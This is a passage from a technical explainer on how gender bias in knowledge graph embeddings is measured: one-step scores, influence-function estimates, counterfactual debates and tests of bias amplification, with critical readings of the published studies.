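4α (male − female) · profession − 4α (male − female) · (person + occupation) − 4α² ‖male − female‖²

Only the first term depends on the profession. The second depends on the person, and the third is the same in every case. The table below gives the changes for Anna, after training on her gender triple, and for Ben, with a step size of 0.01.

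| Change in score | banker | chemist | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, anyone | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Squared distance, Anna | 0.024 | 0.015 | −0.024 |
| Squared distance, Ben | −0.001 | −0.010 | −0.049 |

Moving Ben towards "male" slightly lowers even his score for banker, because his vector plus the occupation relation is already level with banker along the gender direction, and the step moves it past. But the gap between banker and nurse grows by 0.048 for both people. A squared distance therefore ranks professions in the same order as a dot product, but a change of zero no longer means that a profession is neutral. An auditor can conclude that banker leans more male than nurse, but not that either leans male in absolute terms.

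With an ordinary distance, which Bourli used, even the ranking can vary between people, because both the direction of the step and its effect depend on where a person's vector lies. Averaging over everyone therefore affects the result.

DistMult and ComplEx behave like the dot-product version in one respect: the change is the same for everyone. But it no longer equals the step size times the projection. In DistMult it is

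α Σₖ genderₖ × occupationₖ × (maleₖ − femaleₖ) × professionₖ

A coordinate contributes to the one-step measure only if both the gender relation and the occupation relation are nonzero there. A profession's vector could have a large component along the gender direction that doesn't affect the profession's scores, because the occupation relation is zero in those coordinates. The projection would then show an association, while the one-step measure would correctly show none.

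### Bankers and priests

Fisher and colleagues applied the one-step measure to TransE embeddings of Wikidata, for professions with at least 20 holders. The table lists some of the results, with a minus sign for professions that lean female.

| Profession | One-step score | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 | 0% |
| Banker | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 | 4.0% |
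| Engineer | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 | 3.9% |
| Priest | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 | 1.2% |
| Nurse | −0.108 | 212 | 1,896 | 89.9% |
| Activist | −0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 | 61.0% |
| Homekeeper | −0.120 | 1 | 322 | 99.7% |
| Nun | −0.174 | 8 | 1,754 | 99.5% |

Professions at both ends of the ranking are mostly those that one gender dominates in the graph. Some, such as nun, are gendered by definition. Fisher and colleagues leave it to users to decide which professions should be neutral, and give banker, engineer and nurse as likely candidates.

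In training, a difference between two scores works like a difference in log odds, not a difference in percentages. If we interpret the scores this way, one step towards "male" raises the odds of banker against priest by about 3%. Because the size of the step is arbitrary, this figure is useful only for comparing professions within the same model.

The counts alone cannot explain the ranking. Banker has a higher score than priest, even though priests include more men and slightly fewer women than bankers do, which makes them the more male group by both gender share and profession rate. Similarly, activist scores as slightly more female than nurse, although two fifths of activists are men.

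Fisher and colleagues say that the many connections in a graph make it hard to find the reason. At least three explanations are possible. Priests' records may contain other informative facts, such as a religion or a diocese, which would leave less for gender to predict. The model would then be closer to model A for priests and to model B for bankers. Alternatively, the banker vector may be longer. A dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so two professions at the same angle to the gender direction can have different scores. Chance may also contribute, since training starts from random vectors and the published scores don't include an estimate of how much they vary between runs.

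Fisher and colleagues also compared Jewish and African American people, and found that the model associated publishers with Jewish people although the graph has 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers. But publishers make up 1.0% of the 1,588 people recorded as Jewish and only 0.1% of the 16,280 recorded as African American, so the association matches the rates. Restaurateur is a better example of the model departing from the data. The graph has one Jewish and 21 African American restaurateurs, and the rate is also higher among African American people, but the model still associates the profession with Jewish people. With only one Jewish restaurateur, though, this could easily be noise.

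### Data and embeddings in Bourli's tests

To check systematically whether projections follow the data, Bourli compared the size of each profession's projection with its data score (the difference between the profession's rates among men and women). She calculated the correlation separately for male and female professions, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

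| Model | Male professions | Female professions |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| TransH | 0.86 | 0.87 |

TransH is a variant of TransE that projects entities onto a separate plane for each relation before comparing them, so a person can have different positions for gender and occupation. Bourli attributes the contrast to TransE's difficulty with relations that allow several answers, which makes the information in its vectors less clear.

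TransE seems to have learned something about gender despite its near-zero correlations. It ranked bishop, antiquarian, archbishop, flying ace and colonial administrator as the most male professions, and softball player, netballer, glamour model, Playboy Playmate and fashion model as the most female. One gender plainly dominates most of these professions, but they are rare. TransH instead ranked association football player and politician as the most male, and actor and singer as the most female, as the data score does.

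The data score gives much more weight to common professions. In Bourli's subgraph, the difference in rates would be 0.04 percentage points for a profession with 600 holders, all men, but it is 9.2 points for association football players. A model's projections could therefore follow gender shares closely and still have almost no correlation with the data score. The direction of the associations supports this reading, since TransE's vectors matched the direction of the data for 75% of male professions and 98% of female ones, slightly better than TransH's 72% and 88%.

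TransE's projections still appear noisy. Their average size was 0.14 for female professions, 0.07 for male professions and 0.06 for neutral ones. Bourli's vectors have 100 dimensions. If the profession vectors and the gender direction all have length 1, the projections of vectors pointing in random directions would have an average size of about 0.08. By this standard, the typical male profession's projection is no larger than chance would produce, while the projection for softball player, 0.53, is much larger.

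The high correlations for TransH also need to be interpreted carefully. Bourli measured projections along the gender direction in the gender relation's plane, but TransH predicts occupations in the occupation relation's plane. How strongly gender affects those predictions depends on how much of the gender direction remains in the occupation plane.

Even a perfect correlation with the data would not show that a model merely reproduces the data's proportions. Model B would have a perfect correlation if it covered many professions, because its scores are the profession rates, even though it uses nothing except gender. A correlation with the data indicates where an association may have come from, but it doesn't show whether the association exists or measure the predicted shares.

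Bourli also compared her measure with the one-step measure on FB13. For religion, with TransE, the projections correlated with how common a profession was (0.58 for professions that leaned Catholic and 0.45 for those that leaned Jewish), while the one-step scores did not (0.00 and −0.16). She considers this an advantage of the projection, arguing that common professions show more bias in predictions. The two measures could differ here because her TransE uses an ordinary distance, whereas with the dot product they would have had to agree.

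### How far the results depend on the model

Das and colleagues tested the one-step measure more widely. They trained TransE and ComplEx on a single graph of 2.2 million entities from 13 countries and regions, then ranked each place's professions. For the 20 professions with the highest data scores, they averaged the difference between the reciprocal of the rank in the data and the reciprocal of the rank in the embeddings. The results ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. The maximum for 20 professions is about 0.18, which the average approaches when the model ranks all of them far down the list. In several places, therefore, almost none of the top professions in the data were near the top of the model's ranking.

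Das and colleagues conclude that the embedding algorithms alter the bias in the data. However, they measure the bias in the data with Bourli's score, which favors common professions, and this probably again explains part of the gap.

TransE and ComplEx also ranked professions differently. For the US, the UK and Germany, their lists of the 20 most male professions did not overlap, and neither did their lists of the 20 most female. Rare professions may explain some of this. Das and colleagues included any profession with at least one man and one woman, and their lists contain entries such as "charlatan" and "erudite", whose vectors the models must have learned from very few triples. Fisher and colleagues required at least 20 holders per profession, and their lists for the same two models on FB3M overlap more, particularly for women. The models share 12 of the 20 most female professions and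 four of the 20 most male.

The algebra also casts doubt on one comparison between countries. Das and colleagues found that ComplEx's lists differed more from country to country than TransE's, and took this as a sign that ComplEx highlights professions specific to a place. But all countries shared one set of ComplEx vectors, and in ComplEx the one-step change is the same for every person. By the study's formulas, a profession should therefore have the same score in Argentina as in Japan. The lists can differ only because some professions occur in one country's data but not another's. The number of professions ranged from 100 for Kenya to 1,886 for the US.

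The size of the scores means little across models because each model has its own scale. Keidar and colleagues ran the one-step measure on FB15k-237 with four models, and the overall scores for gender were 1.566 for TransE, 0.208 for DistMult, 0.047 for ComplEx and 0.010 for RotatE. These figures do not show that TransE is 150 times as biased as RotatE. The order of the attributes also differed between models, with gender scoring highest in TransE and language in ComplEx.

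The ComplEx result is doubtful. The model's five most female professions included Prime Minister of Canada. It also ranked the right answer first 18.3% of the time and in the top ten equally often, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

Kraft and Usbeck advise using the one-step measure only to compare associations within one kind of embedding. They add that few studies have checked such measures against anything outside the model, so it is unclear how to tell a weak association from random variation. Schwertmann and colleagues compare models by their predictions instead of their vectors. Their method also works for models built on language models, but predictions alone are not enough to distinguish model B from the college model.

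## Changing one person's recorded gender and tracing the facts responsible

A direct test for a learned association is to change one person's gender triple, retrain the model and check whether the person's profession scores move. Retraining for every person takes too long, but *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that estimates the outcome. The paper also estimates how much each fact in the graph contributes to a profession's gender lean. Du, Zheng and colleagues trained TransE, with a squared distance, on the Freebase subset FB5M and examined professions with at least 400 recorded holders, including both women and men.

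### Prediction errors for women and men

The prediction error for a person's profession is the squared distance between person + occupation and the profession's vector, so a smaller error means a higher score. The group measure compares the average errors of the women and men whom the graph records in a profession:

group score = women's average error − men's average error

A positive score means the profession's vector fits its men better than its women, so the profession leans male. If Anna and Ben were the only chemists in the graph, Anna's error would be 0.68 after training on her gender triple, Ben's would be 0.20, and chemist would score 0.48.

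| Profession | Group score | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.087 | 3,110 | 78 | 2.4% |
| Engineer | 0.063 | 3,761 | 113 | 2.9% |
| Singer | 0.015 | 17,260 | 13,155 | 43.3% |
| Animator | −0.017 | 1,342 | 235 | 14.9% |
| Model | −0.031 | 1,595 | 5,876 | 78.7% |
| Nurse | −0.098 | 36 | 466 | 92.8% |

Engineer and nurse lean as expected, but animator leans female although male animators outnumber female ones by almost six to one. Singer leans slightly male, although women make up a far larger share of singers than of animators. Neither base rate explains both results. Gender share would make both professions lean male, because both have more men than women. Profession rate would make animator lean female only if the graph had more than 5.7 men for every woman, and singer would then lean female too. Both scores are small and have no published margins of error,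 so noise could explain some of the reversal.

In the invented population of engineers, the group measure would distinguish model A, which gives every engineer the same score, from model B, which gives male engineers higher scores. But the college model would get the same result as model B. Du and colleagues recognize that other connections in the graph may differ between a profession's women and men, so a gap in errors between the two groups does not show that gender caused it.

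### Estimating the effect of a flip

Their individual measure addresses this problem by changing nothing except one person's gender triple:

individual score = error if the triple says female − error if the triple says male

Each error comes from a version of the model trained with that triple. A positive score means the person would fit the profession better if recorded as a man. One training run took about 40 minutes on a single graphics card, so one extra run for each of the 3,874 engineers would take about 108 days.

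Du and colleagues instead used influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into machine learning. The estimate works as follows:

1. Start from the trained model, whose vectors have settled where the pulls of all the triples roughly balance.
2. Work out how the pull on the person's vector would change if "male" replaced "female" in the gender triple. This is a difference between two gradients.
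3. Work out how strongly the rest of the data would resist a movement of that vector. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this resistance.
4. Divide the change in pull by the resistance to estimate how far the vector would move.
5. Calculate how much that movement would change the error for the person's profession.

To see why this can work, suppose a person's position is a single number, and each of ten facts adds a loss equal to the squared distance between that position and a target. The total loss is lowest when the position is the average of the ten targets. Changing one target from −1 to 1 moves the average by 0.2, and the influence formula gives the same answer without recomputing the average. With 100 facts, the change would move the average by 0.02. A well-connected person moves less because each fact is a smaller part of what determines their vector.

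For TransE the estimate reduces to

individual score ≈ −(c / n) × (person + occupation − profession) · (male − female)

Here *c* is a positive constant and *n* is the resistance, which grows with the number of facts about the person. Apart from the division by *n* and an added constant, this matches the one-step measure for squared distances. For Anna and banker, the dot product is −0.62, so the score is positive and banker leans male. For Anna and nurse, it is 0.58, so nurse leans female. If the resistance were ten times as large, both scores would be a tenth as large.

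In the derivation by Du and colleagues, the resistance equals the number of triples in which the person appears minus the average number for all entities. It is negative for someone with fewer triples than average, because corrupted triples push that person's vector away more than true triples pull it into place. Dividing by a negative resistance would reverse the sign of the score, so Du and colleagues add a positive constant, known as damping. Scores for people with few triples therefore depend partly on the size of that constant.

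### From individuals to professions

The individual scores mostly lean as expected, with engineer and lawyer on the male side and model and actor on the female side. Within each profession, the scores cluster tightly, apart from some outliers. But when Du and colleagues averaged the scores of everyone in each profession, the averages correlated only weakly with the group measure (r ≈ 0.27). Averaging women and men separately and adding the two results raised the correlation to about 0.50.

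Du and colleagues suspect that people's differing surroundings in the graph cause the mismatch. The formula suggests a simpler reason. Suppose that adding the occupation relation to a person's vector gives a position along the gender direction of 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, and that training places a profession at the average of its holders. A profession with 90% men then lies at 0.8. Ignoring differences in resistance, each man's individual score is proportional to −0.2 and each woman's to 1.8. The plain average is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, as it would be for any other mix of men and women. Adding the men's average and the women's average gives 1.6, which reflects the imbalance. The group score is 1.8² − 0.2² = 3.2.

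Real vectors vary in many other directions, so the example matches them only partly. It does fit the finding that women's individual scores for journalist are mostly above zero, while men's spread over a wider range.

### The facts with the most influence

The same method estimates how a profession's group score would change if training left out a given triple. The most influential triples mostly state someone's profession. For singer, the profession relation and its inverse account for 74% of the top 1% of triples whose removal would make the score more male, and 78% of the top 1% whose removal would make it more female.

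Removing a woman's facts tends to make a profession's score more male, and removing a man's facts tends to do the opposite. This makes sense because a triple that records a woman as an actor moves her vector and the actor vector closer together, which lowers women's average error. Facts about people with very many connections have almost no influence on the score.

Some of these findings follow from a shortcut in the method. To speed up the calculation, Du and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, which treats each vector as if it could move without affecting the others. The method can therefore assign influence only to facts that involve the profession or one of its holders. If Anna is an actor born in Warsaw, the triple stating her birthplace may have some influence, but (Warsaw, country, Poland) gets exactly zero. This means the method cannot detect longer chains of facts that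 contribute to a profession's lean. The small influence of well-connected people also comes directly from dividing by their resistance, although the one-number example suggests that the effect is real.

A high influence value does not show which feature of a training example matters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

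### Checking the estimates against retraining

Du and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining the model. For each profession, they removed the 500 most influential facts, retrained TransE from scratch and measured the new group score. They repeated this in steps of 500, up to 5,000 facts. The estimated and actual results correlated above 0.95 for every profession. Removing the same number of random facts hardly changed the scores, so the method finds facts that affect them.

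The correlations are weaker evidence that the estimates are the right size. Both series change steadily as more facts are removed, and two such series correlate strongly even if one changes several times as fast as the other. That seems to have happened here. Judging by the axes of the published plots, the estimates for mathematician reach about −0.17, while the measured score falls by about 0.05 at most. Some error of this kind is to be expected, because *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that such estimates can be inaccurate when a whole group of training examples is removed at once.

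Du and colleagues removed hundreds or thousands of facts in their check. They did not flip single gender triples and retrain, so the accuracy of the individual scores remains untested.

Research on other models gives reason for caution. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. They identified three main causes: damping, retraining from a random start, which can reach a different solution, and stopping training before the model has fully settled, which researchers often do. They conclude that, instead of the effect of retraining, the estimates describe how a finished model would change if training continued without the example while its predictions stayed close to the old ones. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on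 what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that the estimates hold only for a limited period of further training on the changed data.

TransE is much simpler than these networks, but Du and colleagues' method also uses damping. They argue that their measure is easier to interpret than the one-step measure because it represents full retraining. If it instead describes a limited adjustment to a finished model, the two measures are more similar than Du and colleagues suggest.

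### What the flip leaves unchanged

Du and colleagues say that their measure shows causation because everything except gender stays the same, which is correct for the database entry. If the estimate is accurate, a nonzero score means that the entry affects the prediction, as a learned association requires. The score does not necessarily measure the effect of being a woman, because flipping Marie Curie's gender triple, for example, would leave her first name, her marriage to Pierre Curie and her career in science in the graph.

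Those facts can still convey her gender to the model. If the vectors of other people with similar names and marriages lie on the women's side, hers will tend to stay there too. A model could therefore rely heavily on gender through other facts and still show little or no change after the flip, as the college model did.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes a much broader test, under which a prediction about a person is fair if it would be the same had the person's gender been different "in a causal sense". Anything gender affects, such as a choice of degree, may then change too. The triples in a knowledge graph do not show how gender affects education, marriage, career or even whether a person becomes notable enough to record, so applying this test would require a separate causal model of those effects.

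Some philosophers doubt that either test makes sense. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments; it arose overall because women applied more often to competitive ones. A standard causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate variables and estimates the effect of changing only sex. They argue that the two are not separate, because being steered away from mathematics is part of what it means to be a woman in this society. Holding the choice of department fixed would therefore remove part of the category under study.

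They compare this with changing whether someone is Catholic while holding fixed attendance at Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility. These help make Catholicism what it is, rather than merely resulting from it. The objection applies directly to the flip, which holds a woman's whole career fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the answer depends on which imagined alternative counts as most similar to the real case. A male Anna might have attended the same school or her brothers' school, and nothing in the graph favors either alternative.

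The best defense of flipping Anna's recorded gender is that it tests how the model responds to that record, even if nobody can say what would have happened to Anna as a man. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, considers an experiment in which researchers sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The experiment is a good test of whether employers discriminate, even though it changed only a signal of race and not any applicant's race. The gender triple could be a similar signal.

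This defense works for a narrow claim about the model, but the flip still falls short of the résumé experiment. Weinberger requires the experimenter to change enough signals to account for the whole influence under study. A résumé can be written so that the name is the main clue to race, but a record in a knowledge graph may indicate gender through a first name, a spouse, a school and a sports league. Flipping one triple leaves the other signals unchanged.

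Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer a way to make the choice of signals explicit. They treat race or gender as a summary of more detailed attributes, as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. The researcher states which attributes make up the category and changes the category by changing them. An auditor could flip the gender triple alone, then together with the first name, then with other facts as well. Comparing the results would show how much of the model's response depends on the gender triple and how much on the accompanying facts. Readers who dispute which facts belong to gender would still know which ones the auditor had changed.

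Changing a person's recorded gender, however it is done, cannot settle whether a model's response is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that a counterfactual test cannot detect discrimination because the word both describes and condemns an action. Detecting it requires an account of the social meanings and practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings and practices.

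### Agreement with the US census

To validate their measures, Du and colleagues took the gender ratios of occupations from 2018 US census data and matched the occupations by hand with those in Freebase. The table gives the correlations.

| Measure | Plain average | Women and men averaged separately |
|---|---|---|
| One-step measure | 0.470 | 0.590 |
| Individual measure | 0.480 | 0.610 |
| Group measure | – | 0.668 |

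The published p-values imply that the comparison covered just under 40 occupations. With so few, the differences between 0.590, 0.610 and 0.668 are too small to show that one measure is better than another.

Du and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that their measures are valid, but the census ratios are base rates, so the correlations show only that the measures track base rates. A count of the women and men in each Freebase profession would probably also correlate with the census. They do not report that correlation, so it is unclear whether their measures follow the census more closely than the count does.

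In the simplified example with 90% men, the group score of 3.2 is four times the difference between men's share of the profession (0.9) and women's (0.1). The score is four times this difference for any other mix too. If gender were the only thing that distinguished people's vectors, the group measure would measure only the gender share in the training data.

The comparison still rules out the possibility that TransE works like model A. If it did, women and men in the same profession would have similar errors however unequal their numbers. Group scores would be close to zero, and any remaining variation would not be expected to follow the census. The correlation suggests that gender ratios affect how well the model's vectors fit people who already hold a profession, and that the measures pick up more than random variation.

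This reply supports the existence of an association with gender or with facts that stand in for it. Unlike the group measure, the individual measure can in principle separate those two explanations, so its correlation of 0.610 is more informative, provided that the influence estimates are accurate.

Finding an effect beyond base rates would require comparing professions with the same gender share in the graph. If their scores differed by more than a profession's score varies across repeated training runs, something other than the share would have to be responsible. Singer and animator would be good professions to examine first, because the order of their scores contradicts both base rates.

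## Whether models reproduce, shrink or exaggerate the shares in the data

Knowing that a model's scores depend on gender is not enough to predict how many women its answers will contain. To find out, an audit runs the people query, such as (?, occupation, politician), takes the K people with the highest scores and compares women's share of this list with their share of the profession in the data:

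difference = (women in the top K / K) − (women in the profession / everyone in the profession)

If the difference is close to zero, the model reproduces the share in the data. When most people in the profession are men, a positive difference shrinks the imbalance and a negative one amplifies it. The reverse is true when most are women. A large positive difference can turn a male majority into a female one.

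In Wikidata12k, women are 13.4% of the politicians and 20 of the 100 people TransE ranks highest for that profession. If an even split is neutral, the model shrinks the imbalance by 6.6 percentage points. But women in this benchmark are very slightly more likely than men to be politicians, and relative to equal rates, the same list exaggerates that female lean. An auditor therefore has to choose a neutral point before calling a difference amplification.

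### How an accurate ranking can exaggerate

In the invented population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, model B uses only gender and gives each man a 16% probability of being an engineer and each woman 4%. Both figures match the true shares, but the model ranks every man above every woman. The top 1,000 are therefore all men, although women are 20% of the engineers.

If the aim is to find as many engineers as possible, the all-male list is the best one. A list of 50 men contains 8 engineers on average, while a list of 40 men and 10 women, which matches the mix in the profession, contains 6.8. The exaggeration comes from always taking the highest scores. If the model instead drew people at random, with chances proportional to their scores, about 20% of them would be women.

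Recommendation systems can also exaggerate the shares in their data. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) discusses Netflix researcher Harald Steck's example of a user who watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. A list of the films with the highest expected value contains only romances. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes methods that re-rank such lists to bring the mix closer to the user's history, which can make the recommendations somewhat less relevant.

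Better evidence about individuals can remove the effect. Model A, which uses only the engineering degree, would return about 10 women in its top 50. Evidence can also increase the share of women in a list. If the graph records membership of an engineers' society only for 25 male and 25 female engineers, a model that relies on membership will return a top 50 that is half women, again without using gender.

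### Amplification in other kinds of models

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed the original measure of amplification, for models that label photographs. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training set but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the majority gender's share was on average 5.0 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training set, though only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification.

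This measure treats 50% as neutral. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification* that this can reverse the result. In another photo collection that Zhao and colleagues used, men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens but 71% of the people overall, so ovens were associated with women. The trained model strengthened this association, but the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

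Wang and Russakovsky's replacement uses rates. For one profession and two genders, it amounts to

amplification = ½ × [(change in rate for the overrepresented gender) − (change in rate for the other gender)]

where each change is the predicted profession rate minus the rate in the data. Suppose model B labels its top 200 people as engineers, which is the correct number. All of them are men, so men's rate rises from 16% to 20% and women's falls from 4% to 0%, and the amplification is 4 points. The measure has a blind spot, which *DPA* (2024) demonstrates with simulated data. If both groups have equal rates in the data, it stays at zero however skewed the predictions are. For balanced data, the plain difference in shares is more informative.

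The cut-off also affects the result. The model from Zhao and colleagues labeled 75.6% of the people in the photo collection as men, although only 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off to return the right number of men, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. In a people query, K acts as the cut-off, so the equivalent adjustment would set K to the number of people in the profession.

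The choice of comparison data also affects the measured amplification. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same predictions, the amplification score was 0.137 relative to equal numbers of "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to counts from English Wikipedia and −0.125 relative to US labor statistics.

To study when amplification occurs, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, inverted some images in a dataset, treated inverted and normal images as two groups, and varied how strongly group membership correlated with the class the model had to predict. Models amplified the correlation when it was partial, most strongly early in training, when they had learned to recognize the group but not yet the class. When the researchers swapped the roles of group and class, which made the group harder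 to recognize than the class, the models instead weakened the correlation early in training.

By this account, knowledge graph embeddings should be prone to amplification. Gender is easy to learn because it is one relation with two common values, while professions can be hard to tell apart. A chemist's record, for example, looks much like a geologist's. But Hall and colleagues tested only image models with two classes, so applying their findings to embeddings is an analogy. The mathematical analysis in *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that amplification is likely. When one group is larger, standard training can produce a predictor that captures mainly the majority's traits, and moving beyond it takes a minimum amount of extra training.

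In recent tests against labor statistics, some image generators exaggerated gender imbalances and others reduced them. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women appeared in 1–18% of the images of scientists, depending on the model, although they are 48% of scientists in the US labor data. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how far each model's images of occupations departed from an even gender split. Gen-4 exaggerated the imbalance in US labor data by 43.81%, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it.

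### Adding women to two benchmarks

Radstok and colleagues asked whether biased predictions come from embedding models or from their data. They took the five most common professions, counting royalty as one, in each of two datasets, Wikidata12k and DBpedia15k (a subset of DBpedia). For each profession, they counted the women among the 100 people whom TransE and DistMult ranked highest.

They then made the numbers of men and women in these professions more equal and trained the models again. They added women from the full graphs, favoring those whose facts used relations and objects already in the benchmark. In DBpedia15k they also removed some men. They had first tried to create artificial women by interpolating between existing vectors, but this did not balance the predictions.

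The table gives women's share in percent. The first five rows are from Wikidata12k and the rest from DBpedia15k.

| Profession | Original data | TransE | DistMult | Balanced data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Football player | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
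| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Officeholder | 9.1 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 54.2 | 83.8 | 53.0 |
| Athlete | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| Royalty | 29.2 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Sports manager | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Scientist | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 53.6 | 67.7 | 49.0 |

On the original graphs, the predictions are close to the data, and most of the differences favor women. Radstok and colleagues take this to mean that the models are less biased than the data. But the test is very easy to pass for half of the professions, because women are less than 3% of the football players, physicists, athletes, sports managers and scientists in the data. Even a model that returned only men would be within three percentage points.

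The paper's introduction contradicts its table on the figures for politicians. The introduction gives women's share as 20% in the data and 12.4% in TransE's predictions, which would mean the model amplifies the imbalance. The table gives 13.4% in the data and 20% in the predictions. The table is more reliable because its percentages match the counts beside them. Its totals are lower than those in the text, probably because they cover only the triples used for training.

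The gaps between prediction and data are much larger on the balanced graphs. For Wikidata12k, the average absolute gap grows from 2.6 to 24.6 points with TransE and from 3.4 to 15.9 with DistMult. For DBpedia15k, it grows from 3.9 to 15.1 with TransE and from 1.7 to 9.7 with DistMult.

### Are the data at fault?

Radstok and colleagues found that the two models overrepresented women in nine cases out of ten on the original Wikidata12k graph, and that both did so in all five professions on the balanced version. They conclude that the bias comes from the data, not the models, but this is hard to accept by their own criterion. Under that criterion, a model merely reflects its data if its predictions consistently depart from the data on the unbalanced graph but not on the balanced one. If they depart on both, either the model is inherently biased or it has picked up a bias in the data that the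 analysis missed.

The researchers suggest that the larger graph makes the predictions more variable. Sampling variation is too small to explain the results. If TransE's top 100 football players were a random sample from a group that was 49.5% women, the share of women would typically be within about 5 points of that figure, but it is 42 points higher. Random errors would also make the predicted share lower than the share in the data for some professions, and in Wikidata12k this doesn't happen for any.

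Variation between training runs is a better explanation, because one run could shift every profession towards women at once. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification can vary greatly between equally accurate runs. Radstok and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so this explanation remains possible.

The balanced data could also contain a pattern that gender shares don't show. Balancing made the numbers of male and female football players almost equal, but the graph still has fewer women than men overall, so 39.5% of its women are football players, compared with 29.7% of its men. If gender were the only evidence, an accurate ranking would put every woman ahead of every man, and TransE's 91.9% is close to that.

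The same explanation doesn't work for writers. Only 1.6% of the women in the balanced graph are writers, compared with 2.3% of the men, yet women make up three quarters of TransE's list. Politicians and physicists are also more common among the men, but both models still overrepresent women in these professions. The way the researchers chose the extra women may have contributed. These women's facts fit well with the rest of the graph, which could bring their vectors closer to the professions' vectors.

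TransE and DistMult predict different shares of women after training on the same graph. TransE's list of football players is 91.9% women and DistMult's is 50%. For athletes in DBpedia15k, the figures are 45% and 22%. The gender shares in the data therefore do not determine the predictions on their own, but they clearly have a large effect. With TransE, women's share of the predicted physicists rises from 2% to 44% once the graph contains more women.

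### Top 10 and top 100

Bourli concluded the opposite, that embeddings often reinforce the bias in the data. She ran the people query on her Wikidata subgraph for the five most male and the five most female professions. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, the share of men in the lists for male professions and the share of women in the lists for female professions exceeded their shares in the data.

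| Model | Professions | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Male | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| TransE | Female | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TransH | Male | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| TransH | Female | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The excess of women is largest in the top 10 and almost gone by the top 100. For male professions, TransE's lists have slightly too many men at every length, while TransH's shorter lists have too few. The contrast between male and female professions is partly a ceiling effect, because a profession that is 99% male has almost no room for an excess of men.

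The largest figure also comes from only five lists of ten people. With 50 places in total, an excess of 16 points is eight women, and TransH's shortfall of 6 points is three men. If women were about half of each profession, the number of women in random draws would typically vary by three or four, so an excess of eight is suggestive but not conclusive.

Bourli labels professions by profession rate but calculates the expected numbers from gender shares. Of the professions labelled female, the two with the weakest lean had more men than women, and the predictions for them tilted further towards men. She attributes this to the larger number of men in the graph.

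Bourli's artificial graphs provide a more controlled test. They contain only one gender and one occupation for each person. Each occupation is labelled male or female, and each place in it goes to a person of that gender with probability 0.8. Bourli used five graphs with equal numbers of men and women and five with 70% men. She ran the people query on 20,000 people from the test data, with K between 10 and 500, and counted the occupations that showed amplification.

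In the graphs with equal numbers of men and women, TransE amplified the dominant gender in fewer occupations as K grew. TransH did not amplify it. In the graphs with 70% men, the amplification of men in male occupations increased with K.

These graphs closely resemble the example of the engineers. If training leaves out a person's occupation, gender is the only remaining evidence about it. An accurate model would then rank only men at the top of the list for a mostly male occupation, although a fifth of the people in it are women. Good predictions should therefore produce some amplification here, so the absence of amplification in TransH needs more explanation than TransE's result does.

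### Why the two studies disagree

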